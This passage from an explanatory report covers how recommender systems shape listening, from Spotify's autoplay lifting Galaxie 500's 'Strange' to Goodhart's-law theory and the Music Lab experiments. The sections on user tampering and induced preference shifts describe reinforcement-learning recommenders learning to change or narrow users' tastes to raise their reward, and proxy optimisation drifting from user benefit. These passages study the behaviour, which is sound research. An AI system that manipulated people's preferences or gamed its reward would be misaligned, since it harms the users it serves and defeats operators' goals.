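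Glenn McDonald, Spotify's "data alchemist", read the post and looked into it. Stereogum's *Why Is The Obscure B-Side "Harness Your Hopes" Pavement's Top Song On Spotify?* (2020) recounts what he told Krukowski. Plays of "Strange" had jumped in January 2017, when Spotify switched on the autoplay setting for every listener. Autoplay continues with similar music after the listener's own choice ends. Spotify's software had classified "Strange" as sounding like a lot of other music, so it came up often in autoplay. Krukowski said McDonald thought the blog post had identified something people at Spotify hadn't realised.

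In a simplified version of autoplay, a song's plays depend heavily on how many other songs it resembles. Suppose that when an album ends, the software picks at random from the 50 songs in the catalogue most similar to the last track. A very unusual song might be among the 50 most similar for only 200 other tracks, while a song with a common tempo and structure might be among them for 20,000. The second song would then get many more plays, even if listeners liked both equally and nobody had asked for either.

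The rise could then have reinforced itself. In *Algorithms and Humility (and All the Days the Music Doesn't Die)* (2024), McDonald explains that the large play button on an artist's Spotify page plays the artist's ten most popular tracks first, starting with the most popular. If the button worked the same way in 2017, everyone who pressed it to find out about Galaxie 500 would have heard "Strange" first once autoplay had made it the band's top song. Krukowski did complain that "Strange" had come to represent the band for people who discovered them through Spotify.

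Krukowski also worried that autoplay might be picking out and rewarding the most "normal" song in every band's catalogue. He considered "Strange" slightly faster and louder than most of the band's songs, with a steadier backbeat and a more predictable structure. McDonald had investigated only one song and wanted more information before making a final judgement about autoplay in general. Spotify refused Stereogum an interview with McDonald and confirmed only that the statements on Krukowski's blog were accurate.

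Later retellings are more confident than Stereogum's account, in which Krukowski asks whether autoplay favours "normal" songs and skipping does not come up. A review in The Rumpus (2024) of *Filterworld*, Kyle Chayka's book on algorithms and culture, reports that Spotify's analyst concluded that "Strange" had done well because it was generic. Library Futures' *Track 6* (2025), also based on the book, calls it the band's most generic song and adds that listeners were less likely to skip it. Chayka may have learned more from his own interviews, but neither retelling mentions any new data.

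Similarity would have led autoplay to start "Strange" unusually often, whereas low skipping would mean that listeners let it run unusually often once it had started, and the software may have learned from that. Spotify could separate the two explanations by counting how often autoplay started each Galaxie 500 song and what share of those plays ended in a skip, but it has not published either number.

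Critics also dispute that any of this is new. Fluxblog's *The Empty Snobbery of Filterworld* (2024) points out that bands had unrepresentative hits long before streaming, and offers an opposite example in The Kills, whose top song on Spotify sums up their style perfectly. A single example, whether The Kills or "Strange", can neither establish nor refute a general tendency towards typical songs. A proper test would measure how typical each song is of its band, across thousands of bands, and check whether the more typical songs gained more plays after January 2017.

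McDonald's 2024 essay also describes a case in which odd output was easy to explain. McDonald had written a simple algorithm to play a varied sample of an artist's work, and Spotify turned it into a series of playlists billed as each artist's "essential tracks". The one for The Big Bopper, a rock and roll singer who died in 1959, includes short news clips and songs that are not available to stream. McDonald explained that the rules are meant to draw on several albums, but this singer recorded very little and all his albums appeared after his death. McDonald was also fairly sure that the original version had filters for duration and availability that would have removed the worst choices. A designer can trace a strange result to its cause when the algorithm has a few readable rules, but not when it relies on a similarity score that combines many features of a song's sound.

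### A B-side by Pavement

"Harness Your Hopes" appears to be another case of the same effect. The American band Pavement recorded it for a 1997 album, left it off, and put it on a minor release in 1999. By November 2020 it had over 28 million plays on Spotify, seven million more than "Cut Your Hair", which was a hit in the 1990s. Stephen Malkmus, who wrote the song, heard it in a bakery and at first thought it was by the Rolling Stones.

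Stereogum's reporter checked old copies of Pavement's Spotify page in the Wayback Machine. The song first appeared among the band's popular tracks in 2017, at the top of the list. The timing fits autoplay, but less closely than it does for "Strange", because Stereogum dates the jump only to the year and Spotify doesn't publish the history of a song's plays. Nobody from Spotify has said how the extra listeners found the song.

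Karas (2020), in *Autoplaying the Hits, Weekend at Eddie's, Slowed & Reverb, 6ix9ine, DJ Screw*, noticed that the song had also become a favourite on Apple Music and TikTok, where Spotify's autoplay has no influence. Spotify may have started the revival, with people then carrying the song elsewhere. Alternatively, listeners in 2017 may simply have liked it and would have found it sooner or later. It had been a minor fan favourite since a 2008 reissue, and Malkmus thinks it should have been on the album. Its popularity on other services in 2020 fits both explanations. Play counts from those services from early 2017 onwards would help distinguish between them by showing whether plays rose at the same time as Spotify's or a year later.

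The later figures are also of limited use. By May 2024 the song had 148 million Spotify streams, compared with 42 million for "Cut Your Hair", but it had already gone viral on TikTok twice.

### Two all-time charts

Comparing services is a natural way to look for an algorithm's influence, since each has its own recommender system and nearly the same catalogue. Dalla Riva's *The Algorithm Giveth and The Algorithm Taketh Away* compares the most streamed songs in Spotify's history with a list Apple Music released for its tenth anniversary. The top two songs are the same on both lists, as are half of the top ten, but there are some large differences further down.

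| Song | Rank on Spotify | Rank on Apple Music |
|---|---|---|
| "Starboy", The Weeknd | 3 | 12 |
| "Sweater Weather", The Neighbourhood | Top 10 | 154 |
| "The Night We Met", Lord Huron | 18 | Outside the top 1,000 |
| "Every Breath You Take", The Police | 39 | Outside the top 1,000 |
| "505", Arctic Monkeys | 89 | Outside the top 1,000 |

"Sweater Weather" came out in 2013 and reached number 14 on the main American singles chart. In 2019 it was still outside Spotify's all-time top 1,000. After going viral on TikTok in 2020, it rose rapidly on Spotify's list but did far less well on Apple Music. "505" has over 2.4 billion streams on Spotify but barely 100 million plays on YouTube.

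Dalla Riva, who works on personalisation for a music streaming service, thinks Spotify's algorithms most likely favour certain songs for "a million small reasons" that nobody chose. He suspects they generally favour relaxed indie and alternative rock that is unobtrusive as background music. "Strange" and "Harness Your Hopes" are also indie rock, but a few songs that people picked out for being odd are weak evidence of a general pattern.

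He acknowledges that the audiences differ. Spotify has listeners in different countries and income groups, and it has a free tier with advertising, which Apple Music lacks. These differences could explain much of the gap for "Sweater Weather". If TikTok's users are younger than average, and younger listeners are more likely to use a free service, then a TikTok craze would send more people to Spotify than to Apple Music even if neither company recommended the song. The lists also cover different periods, because Spotify launched in 2008 and Apple's list covers ten years. That matters little for a song that took off in 2020, but it could matter for an older song like "Every Breath You Take".

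Dalla Riva's examples are also selective. They are all songs that did better on Spotify, and any comparison of two lists of a thousand songs will show some large gaps. A better comparison would take listeners of the same age, in the same country and on paid plans, and follow a song's weekly plays on both services. If the gap opened in the week that one service changed its algorithm, and the extra plays came from recommendations rather than searches, the algorithm would be a much more likely cause. The existing comparison shows that the same song can perform very differently on two services, but does not establish why.

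### The song that followed everything

In 2024 many Spotify users complained that autoplay played Sabrina Carpenter's pop hit "Espresso" after whatever they had been listening to. Morgan Sung, who presents KQED's podcast *Close All Tabs*, heard it after a playlist of instrumental film scores. "Espresso" sounds nothing like the score of *Interstellar*, which is hard to reconcile with McDonald's earlier account that autoplay picks similar music.

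Some users suspected that Carpenter's team had paid for the plays. Artists and streaming services do make promotional deals, and in November 2020 Spotify had announced a scheme, now called Discovery Mode, that gives songs priority in autoplay in return for a lower royalty. But Sung thought it more likely that Spotify kept recommending "Espresso" because she had played it before. Liz Pelly, a journalist who has covered Spotify for years, told Sung that the company can use its data to predict which songs a listener won't skip, which is different from knowing what the listener likes. Dalla Riva mentions, but doesn't believe, another theory that major labels were forcing Spotify to favour the song.

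No one has confirmed a cause. If Sung's explanation is right, a new account that has never played "Espresso" should hear it much less often, which anyone could check. Keeping a count of what plays would also help, because a listener notices "Espresso" after a film score and forgets the dozens of times that something suitable came on.

### Faults at Facebook and Instagram

In late 2021, Facebook's engineers saw a surge in views of posts that fact-checkers had rated as misleading, which the ranker was supposed to push down. They could not find the cause at first, and the surge faded and returned over several months until they fixed a software bug in March 2022. The Verge obtained an internal report that called the episode a "massive ranking failure". Meta, which owns Facebook, confirmed the bug but said that it had coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics and had no meaningful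 long-term effect on them.

Both descriptions could be accurate. If, hypothetically, misleading posts made up 1 in every 1,000 views, a 50% increase would bring them to 1.5 in every 1,000. That would be a serious failure for the team responsible for suppressing such posts, but it would barely change a measure of everything people see on Facebook. Outsiders would need to know the number of extra views and the share of users who received them to judge the size of the effect.

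In February 2025, Instagram users reported that Reels, the app's feed of short videos, had filled with violent and gory clips. Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that caused the app to recommend videos it should not have, but it did not publicly explain the error. The fault could have been in the ranker, in the filter that removes unsuitable videos before ranking, or in the labels that the filter relies on. Users would have seen the same kind of feed in each case.

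In these two incidents, unlike in the music cases, Meta had a clear rule about what its systems should do, so everyone could agree that something had gone wrong. Spotify has no rule about which Galaxie 500 song should be the most popular, so an engineer who traced the success of "Strange" to a similarity score would still have to decide whether there was anything to fix.

### How to trace an effect

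An investigator usually starts by dating the change. McDonald could date the rise of "Strange" to a particular month because Spotify logs every play, whereas an outsider using archived web pages can identify the year at best. The investigator then considers whatever the company changed around that time as a possible cause.

A match in time is weak evidence on its own, because a large service changes constantly and almost any jump will coincide with some update. Searching only recent changes can also miss the cause. According to the internal report, the Facebook bug had been in the system long before it had any noticeable effect. A match in time is more convincing when other details also fit the suspected change. If autoplay caused the extra plays of "Strange", most of them should have started automatically after another song ended, and few should have come from listeners who had switched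 autoplay off.

The investigator also has to rule out causes outside the recommender system. For a song, these include a prominent playlist, a film soundtrack, a reissue or a TikTok craze. Malkmus and many fans online assumed that a playlist was behind "Harness Your Hopes". Krukowski had already ruled out a playlist for "Strange", which is one reason his is the better case.

Comparing the song with others by the same band removes another possibility, that the band as a whole became more popular. Suppose that "Strange" and an average Galaxie 500 song each had 100 plays a day before the change. Afterwards "Strange" has 500 and the average song has 150. The effect specific to "Strange" is then

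(500 − 100) − (150 − 100) = 350 plays a day

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that without the change, plays of all the band's songs would have grown by the same amount. Anything else that affected only "Strange" would also be counted as an effect of autoplay. Comparing plays on another streaming service can help separate these causes, since a mention in a film should raise plays everywhere, while a change to Spotify's settings should at first raise them only on Spotify.

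The most direct test is to run the system again without the suspected part. Netflix could rebuild its categories without Perry Mason in about an afternoon, because they depend only on the tags and the rules. Autoplay is harder to test because it involves people. Spotify could have left the setting off for a random group of listeners in January 2017 and compared how often the two groups played "Strange", much as Netflix froze its algorithms for some subscribers in the 2025 test. But once autoplay had pushed "Strange" to the top of the band's page, listeners without autoplay would also have seen it there and played it, so the experiment would have understated the effect.

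Only the operator can run most of these tests, and even a good experiment may show that an effect exists without explaining it. This happened when Twitter measured how its ranker amplified political content. Maria Eriksson, a researcher who co-wrote a critical book about Spotify, told Stereogum that only a company's engineers could say how such a system works, and that she wasn't sure even they could.

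### How common are such effects?

Case reports can't answer this, because nobody knows how many cases exist. Suppose 100,000 bands have music on a service, and each has a one in a thousand chance of acquiring an unlikely top song for some reason unrelated to recommendations. About 100 bands would then have one. A journalist could write about any of them, and for a few, the song's rise would coincide with a change to the service by chance. The two songs from 2017 might be rare accidents, or they might be the only noticed examples of an effect on most of the catalogue.

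The cases that reach the public are also not typical. Krukowski is a writer as well as a drummer, he watched his band's numbers, and a Spotify employee happened to read his blog. Most musicians have none of these advantages. A song that has risen is also much easier to notice than one that autoplay passes over. If "Strange" took plays from other bands' songs, each may have lost only a few, giving its owner no reason to ask Spotify about it.

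A case report also cannot establish what would have happened otherwise. With autoplay off, "Strange" would probably have had fewer plays, and Krukowski is certain that it would not have become the band's top song. But another Galaxie 500 song might have become the top song for equally arbitrary reasons, since a small early lead can grow through cumulative advantage, in which popular things attract attention because they are popular. Answering the question would require observing many runs of the same market from the same starting point, whereas Spotify's history provides only one.

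## Theory: why a proxy and a goal come apart under optimisation

Netflix's engineers found that a model could get better at predicting its reward and still do worse in a live test. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how this happens or how bad it gets.

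### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The streaming examples here are invented.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a service ranks new series by the share of their first 200 viewers who finish, the top series is probably good, but its first 200 viewers were probably also unusually patient. Its completion rate will therefore tend to fall as more people watch. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable, because selecting for high scores on any inexact proxy also selects for errors that raise the score.

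Extremal failure occurs when a pattern holds in the ordinary range but breaks outside it. Among members who watch between 2 and 15 hours a week, those who watch more may well be happier. If a ranker pushes some people to 50 hours, they are outside the range where anyone observed that pattern, and some of them will be lonely, ill or asleep while the video plays.

In the causal variant, the operator changes the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. Members with long watchlists might cancel less often because people who like the catalogue both save more titles and stay subscribed. If the service starts adding titles to everyone's watchlist automatically, the lists will grow but members will cancel as often as before.

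Adversarial failure needs another party with its own aims. If a podcast service promotes shows by completed episodes, a producer can cut a one-hour episode into six ten-minute ones and collect six completions for the same hour of listening. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to claim it.

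The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More data would correct the completion rate of the lucky series, but it would not correct the mistake about watchlists, which the service already measures perfectly. An A/B test of the automatic additions would expose that mistake.

### What selection costs

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let each title's proxy score be its value to the user plus an error, where the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of a title with a given score is

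expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half the score. A title with a score of 3 therefore has an expected value of 1.5.

This is a mild problem. The operator should still choose the title with the highest score, but expect less from it than the score suggests. A title with a score of 4, for example, has an expected value of 2. The ranking can be wrong if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a new title scores 3 but has little data, so its error variance is 4. Its expected value is only 0.6, while an established title with a score of 2 and an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1. A ranker that sorted by raw scores would put the new title first. The popularity prior in *GenPage* guards against this mistake.

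Selection does far more harm when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Under a bell curve, a title that scores 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to have a value of 3 and an error of 3 than a value of 0 and an error of 6, so very high scores still indicate high value.

Now suppose that one title in 1,000 gets an extra 10 points because people play it to fall asleep and leave it running all night. In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, about seven would have this bonus, and they would take the top seven places. Their average value would be 0, the same as for titles picked at random. The title in eighth place would score a little over 5 and have an expected value of about 2.7. An operator that showed each member 500 titles would hardly notice the problem, but if it showed only the top five, all of them would be titles with the bonus.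 If the error were truly heavy-tailed, there would be bonuses of every size, so raising the cutoff score would only select titles with bigger bonuses.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for errors that are independent of value. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected items grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value eventually falls back to that of an unselected item. They note that bounding the reward prevents this failure. A streaming service could do this by, for example, not counting uninterrupted play beyond two hours.

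*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, a high correlation between proxy and goal gives little assurance that optimising the proxy will serve the goal. By the paper's rough rule, safely selecting the top 1 per cent of items requires a correlation of 0.99995. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Filling the hundred most prominent places on a Netflix home page means selecting about 1.4 per cent of the catalogue.

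These proofs don't show whether a real recommender system's errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score the output of language models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Watch time seems more likely to have heavy tails, because a television can keep playing when nobody is watching.

The independence assumption also matters. If error and value are independent, picking from everything above a threshold is never worse on average than picking at random, but without independence it can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst items have the heaviest-tailed errors, so stronger selection drives expected value down without limit. Enraging posts on a social feed might behave somewhat like this if they are worse than average and occasionally get an enormous response.

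### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also fail without measurement error if it leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system with four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is their sum. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the quantities' squares is capped at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

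The following numbers illustrate the process, assuming no quantity can fall below zero. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, as it might with a chronological feed.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

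The proxy rises throughout. Total benefit rises with it at first, because the system starts with plenty of diversity and very little revenue. After the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy lowers total benefit, which ends below its starting level. Anyone who compared the two only during the first half would have seen them always rise together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any fixed proxy that omits at least one quantity, under several assumptions. People must value every quantity, and every quantity must count towards a shared limit. Pushing too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, for example because each quantity brings diminishing returns. The system must keep optimising until the proxy is as high as possible. At least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage, and if it can fall without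 limit, total benefit can too.

Real services only partly satisfy these assumptions. A better model of members' tastes can improve revenue, quality and diversity together, which in effect raises the limit of 100. No operator optimises forever. The omitted quantities may also affect the proxy indirectly, since members who find the page monotonous may watch less. The theorem is therefore most relevant to services whose operators have already made the easy improvements, and to quantities that hardly affect viewing, such as the interests of people who don't use the service.

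### When people watch more than they want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study an operator that aims only to make users happy but fails because it assumes that people do what they want. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

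In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user consumes one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, and the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. While it does, each item brings an average value of v, and afterwards items bring nothing. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. The researchers take the reflective side's view as the measure of benefit.

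A session then has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p). This gives

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects a negative benefit doesn't open the app. The results below use v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
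| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

If an operator made its content steadily harder to put down, the user's sessions would triple in length, and then the user would leave the platform. The setting that maximises engagement gives the user no benefit.

Suppose instead that the operator improves its catalogue, so that p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.8. The average session is again five items long, so session length alone cannot distinguish the two cases, even though the benefit is now 10 instead of 1.

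Engagement can also mislead even when viewers aren't acting on impulse. If a service replaces a 90-minute documentary with an eight-part series containing the same information, viewers who want to know the ending will watch for longer and get less from each hour. But content that is hard to put down is often also more enjoyable, so a rise in p is not always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues show that benefit can rise with p at first, if value per item also rises, but then fall.

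### Telling good engagement from bad

The simplest check is to ask people how long they meant to watch. In the third row of the table, the user wants two items and watches five, so the three extra items give p = 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The operator can also compare satisfaction after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, then under the model the content is valuable but also hard to stop watching.

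Another sign is longer sessions combined with fewer visitors. Suppose a second user has less to do in the evenings, so W is 0.5. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.85, the first user leaves and the second stays. The average session among remaining users rises from 6 items to 7.7, so a dashboard of time spent per active user would show an improvement, even though total viewing by the two users falls from 12 items to 7.7.

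Changes to the interface can also help show whether people want what they are watching. A suggested break makes little difference to someone who wants another episode, but it gives someone who is watching on impulse a chance to stop. A large drop in viewing after breaks would suggest that much of it was unwanted. If autoplay raises the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip probably has a higher p. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that such inferences depend on the designer's understanding of what the feature does. A break might also drive people away because it is annoying, so it makes sense to survey the people who left.

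### Changing the viewer's tastes

The models above keep people's tastes fixed. If recommendations can change tastes, a system rewarded over a long period can also raise its reward by changing them. Suppose a member plays a recommended documentary 30 per cent of the time and a recommended reality show 20 per cent of the time. Recommending documentaries for 30 nights brings nine plays on average. But if ten nights of reality shows would raise the chance of playing one to 50 per cent, recommending reality shows for all 30 nights would bring an average of twelve plays, two in the first ten nights and ten in the remaining twenty.

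A system that considers each night separately would choose documentaries. A system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total reward scores each recommendation roughly as

reward now + γ × the best total reward available afterwards

where γ is the weight on the future. If γ is close to 1, this system would choose reality shows, provided that it had enough data to discover the effect. Nobody would have told it to change anyone's tastes.

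Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this behaviour user tampering. They use causal diagrams to show how an incentive for it arises in designs common in the research literature. In their simulation of media recommendation, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to make recommendations that changed the simulated users' preferences.

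Setting γ to zero may not be enough to prevent this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time for 100 sports fans and 50 per cent of the time for 100 people with varied tastes, an average of 70 per cent. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises to about 77 per cent even though the predictions are no better.

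A learner that considers only the next click has no way to discover that making its users more predictable can improve its later performance. Krueger and colleagues added an outer layer of training that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. A learner that happened to make its users more predictable was more likely to be kept. In their simulation, recommenders trained this way caused earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests, although the performance measure was the same as before. Moving the learners between groups of users, so that none could benefit from the changes it caused, fixed the problem in very simple tests but didn't work well in the simulated recommender.

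A company that runs several rankers for two months and keeps the winner also chooses after users have had time to change. This could have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one, since a company compares far fewer versions than a training run does.

Even a well-meaning operator can choose a bad setting if it misjudges how easily users' tastes change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the recommender has already supplied. They compared 100,000 settings of a simple algorithm, using a proxy that underestimated this drift. The proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across all the settings, but the setting with the highest proxy score achieved only 986 on the goal, while the best setting achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the example as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

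In *Estimating and Penalising Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the incentive to change users' tastes by penalising such changes. They scored each recommender against the simulated users' final tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Tastes used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
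|---|---|---|
| Final tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without the penalty looks better when judged by users' final tastes, but useless by the other two standards. An operator that measured satisfaction only at the end would pick it. Which tastes should count is an ethical question, though. Someone who has learned to love opera from a streaming service might reasonably object to a system that kept recommending what they liked as a teenager.

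### From an incentive to evidence

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three easily confused claims about a system's incentive to change its users. The incentive is present if changing users would raise the system's performance. It is revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn the behaviour, given enough data and capacity. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Their simulations show that all three can be true together, but only for artificial users. Krueger and colleagues stress that these users' tastes shift "by construction", and that their finding concerns how training can increase the shift.

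Even the first claim takes some work to establish for deployed systems. Netflix's contextual bandit treats each visit separately, which should hide much of the incentive. Rewards for return visits, like those Netflix and Google have tested, could reveal some of it again. But even with such a reward, changing someone's tastes may not be an effective way to bring them back, and the model may not have learned to do this.

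A change in people's viewing after they joined a service would not show that the ranker had changed their tastes either, because they might have grown older, followed a fashion or found titles that suited their existing tastes. A better test would randomly assign members to a ranker trained on immediate rewards or one trained on long-term rewards. After several months, both groups would choose from the same randomly selected titles. A difference in their choices would be evidence that the rankers had affected their tastes differently. If the long-term group had also moved towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, that would support the claim that the reward was responsible.

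### When a proxy is good enough

An operator could object that these models don't describe any real service. Companies revise their proxies, as Netflix does with its reward, dissatisfied subscribers can leave, and people usually watch things because they like them. The theory supports each of these points under certain conditions.

Revising the proxy works in the four-quantity example if the operator stops at the midpoint, where total benefit is 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. The proxy must always contain the quantities that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use, the operator must update it before the system has moved very far, and the system must not waste resources. Benefit then rises until the quantities in the proxy are no longer worth more than the best one outside it. This is difficult to apply because the operator has to know how much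 diversity and well-being remain, and it left them out of the proxy because they were hard to measure. Frequent revision helps little if every revision relies on the same incomplete data.

The freedom to leave limits the harm to users but doesn't ensure that they benefit much. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, the user's benefit falls from 4 to zero before the user leaves. A good competitor raises W and makes people leave sooner. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. People who underestimate their own impulsiveness may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. The freedom to leave also offers little protection against a change in tastes, since someone whose tastes have adapted to the service may feel satisfied with it.

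*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if a proxy such as engagement is within ε of a goal such as user value for every possible policy, then choosing the best policy by the proxy loses at most 2ε. The proxy can overrate the chosen policy by at most ε and underrate the truly best one by at most ε, so the bound holds however hard the system optimises. A proxy that is accurate only for the policies tested so far gives no such guarantee, because optimisation may lead to policies unlike any of them. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a compatible result, that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very hard to put down and all of it has roughly equal value.

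A subscription service with several thousand professionally made titles probably comes closer to these conditions than an open social feed. The feed draws on billions of posts, so its ranker can find much more extreme scores, and many of the people who write the posts watch what spreads.

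## Simulations and artificial music markets: how feedback loops create hits nobody chose

In a recommender system's feedback loop, a song near the top of the page gets more plays than it would lower down. The service trains the next version of the ranker on those plays, so the new version scores the song more highly and puts it nearer the top. The plays reflect the song's position as well as its appeal, and a ranker that treats every play as a sign of taste can't separate the two.

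A live service can't be rerun from the start, so researchers have studied this loop with mathematical models, simulations, and small music markets that they built and could run several times.

### Two equally good songs

Suppose two equally good songs start with one play each. Every new listener plays one of them, and the chance of choosing a song equals its share of the plays so far. The first listener is equally likely to choose either. If they choose song A, it has two of the three plays, so the second listener chooses it with probability 2/3. After two listeners, the possibilities for song A are

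two new plays: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

one new play: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3

no new plays: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

The pattern continues, so after 100 listeners A is equally likely to have gained any number of plays from 0 to 100. Its share of the plays eventually settles, and is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. A therefore has a 10 per cent chance of ending with at least 90 per cent of the plays, and B has the same chance, which makes it 20 per cent likely that one of two equally good songs ends up that far ahead. This is cumulative advantage in its simplest form, and anyone who saw only the final chart would probably conclude that the winner was much better.

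The earliest plays matter most. The first play raises a song's share from 50 to 67 per cent, while the thousandth changes it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If each song had started with ten plays, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than 1 in 100,000.

A ranker doesn't have to respond in proportion to popularity. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, analysed a system that always recommends whichever of two products is ahead. Let p be the chance that a customer would pick the first product unaided, and r the chance that they accept the recommendation. The first product's chance of making the next sale is then

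p(1 − r) + r while it leads

p(1 − r) while it trails

With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the product's share settles at 85 per cent in about 73 per cent of runs. In the other 27 per cent, its share settles at 35 per cent and it loses, although 70 per cent of customers would have chosen it. This can happen only if people follow recommendations often enough to outweigh their own preferences. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.25, the favourite always wins, and the recommendations raise its share from 90 to 93 per cent.

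### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested cumulative advantage on real people. Their experiment, Music Lab, had 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers. Music Lab offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to hear, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it.

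The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", whose members also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent group as the measure of its quality, meaning its appeal to this audience, which may differ from its artistic merit.

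The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In the second, participants who could see the download counts got a single column, sorted from most to least downloaded. That column was in effect a simple recommender system that gave everyone in a world the same ranking.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Each song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the version with the sorted column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

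People may choose songs at the top of the sorted column because they trust other listeners or simply because they start there. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, reanalysed the original data and found that position strongly affected what people chose. The second version is therefore weaker evidence of herd behaviour itself, but it is still relevant to recommender systems, which influence people largely through position.

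Music Lab ran the same market repeatedly in parallel worlds, which Spotify could not do for Galaxie 500's "Strange". If a song came first in one world and thirtieth in another, neither the song nor the audience could explain the difference, because the researchers had assigned people to worlds at random. An ordinary A/B test wouldn't reveal this, because its groups usually share the same charts, press coverage and past play counts. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because no amount of knowledge about the songs or the audience would be enough.

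Music Lab left out advertising, critics and conversations with friends, so the researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets. But even in the experiment, early leaders could still lose ground. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world's downloads and found that the later downloads matched the songs' quality more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the sorted column. This is probably because a weak song near the top gets many listeners, but a smaller share of them download it. The two-song example lacks this correction because neither song is better.

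### Training on data the system has influenced

The Music Lab site counted downloads but did not learn anyone's tastes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated systems that do. Their 100 artificial users had fixed tastes, and each picked one item at every step, never the same one twice. A user chose the item with the highest value of

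known value to the user × rank^(−0.8)

An item in tenth place has its value multiplied by about 0.16, so a user would pick it over the top item only if it was worth more than six times as much to them.

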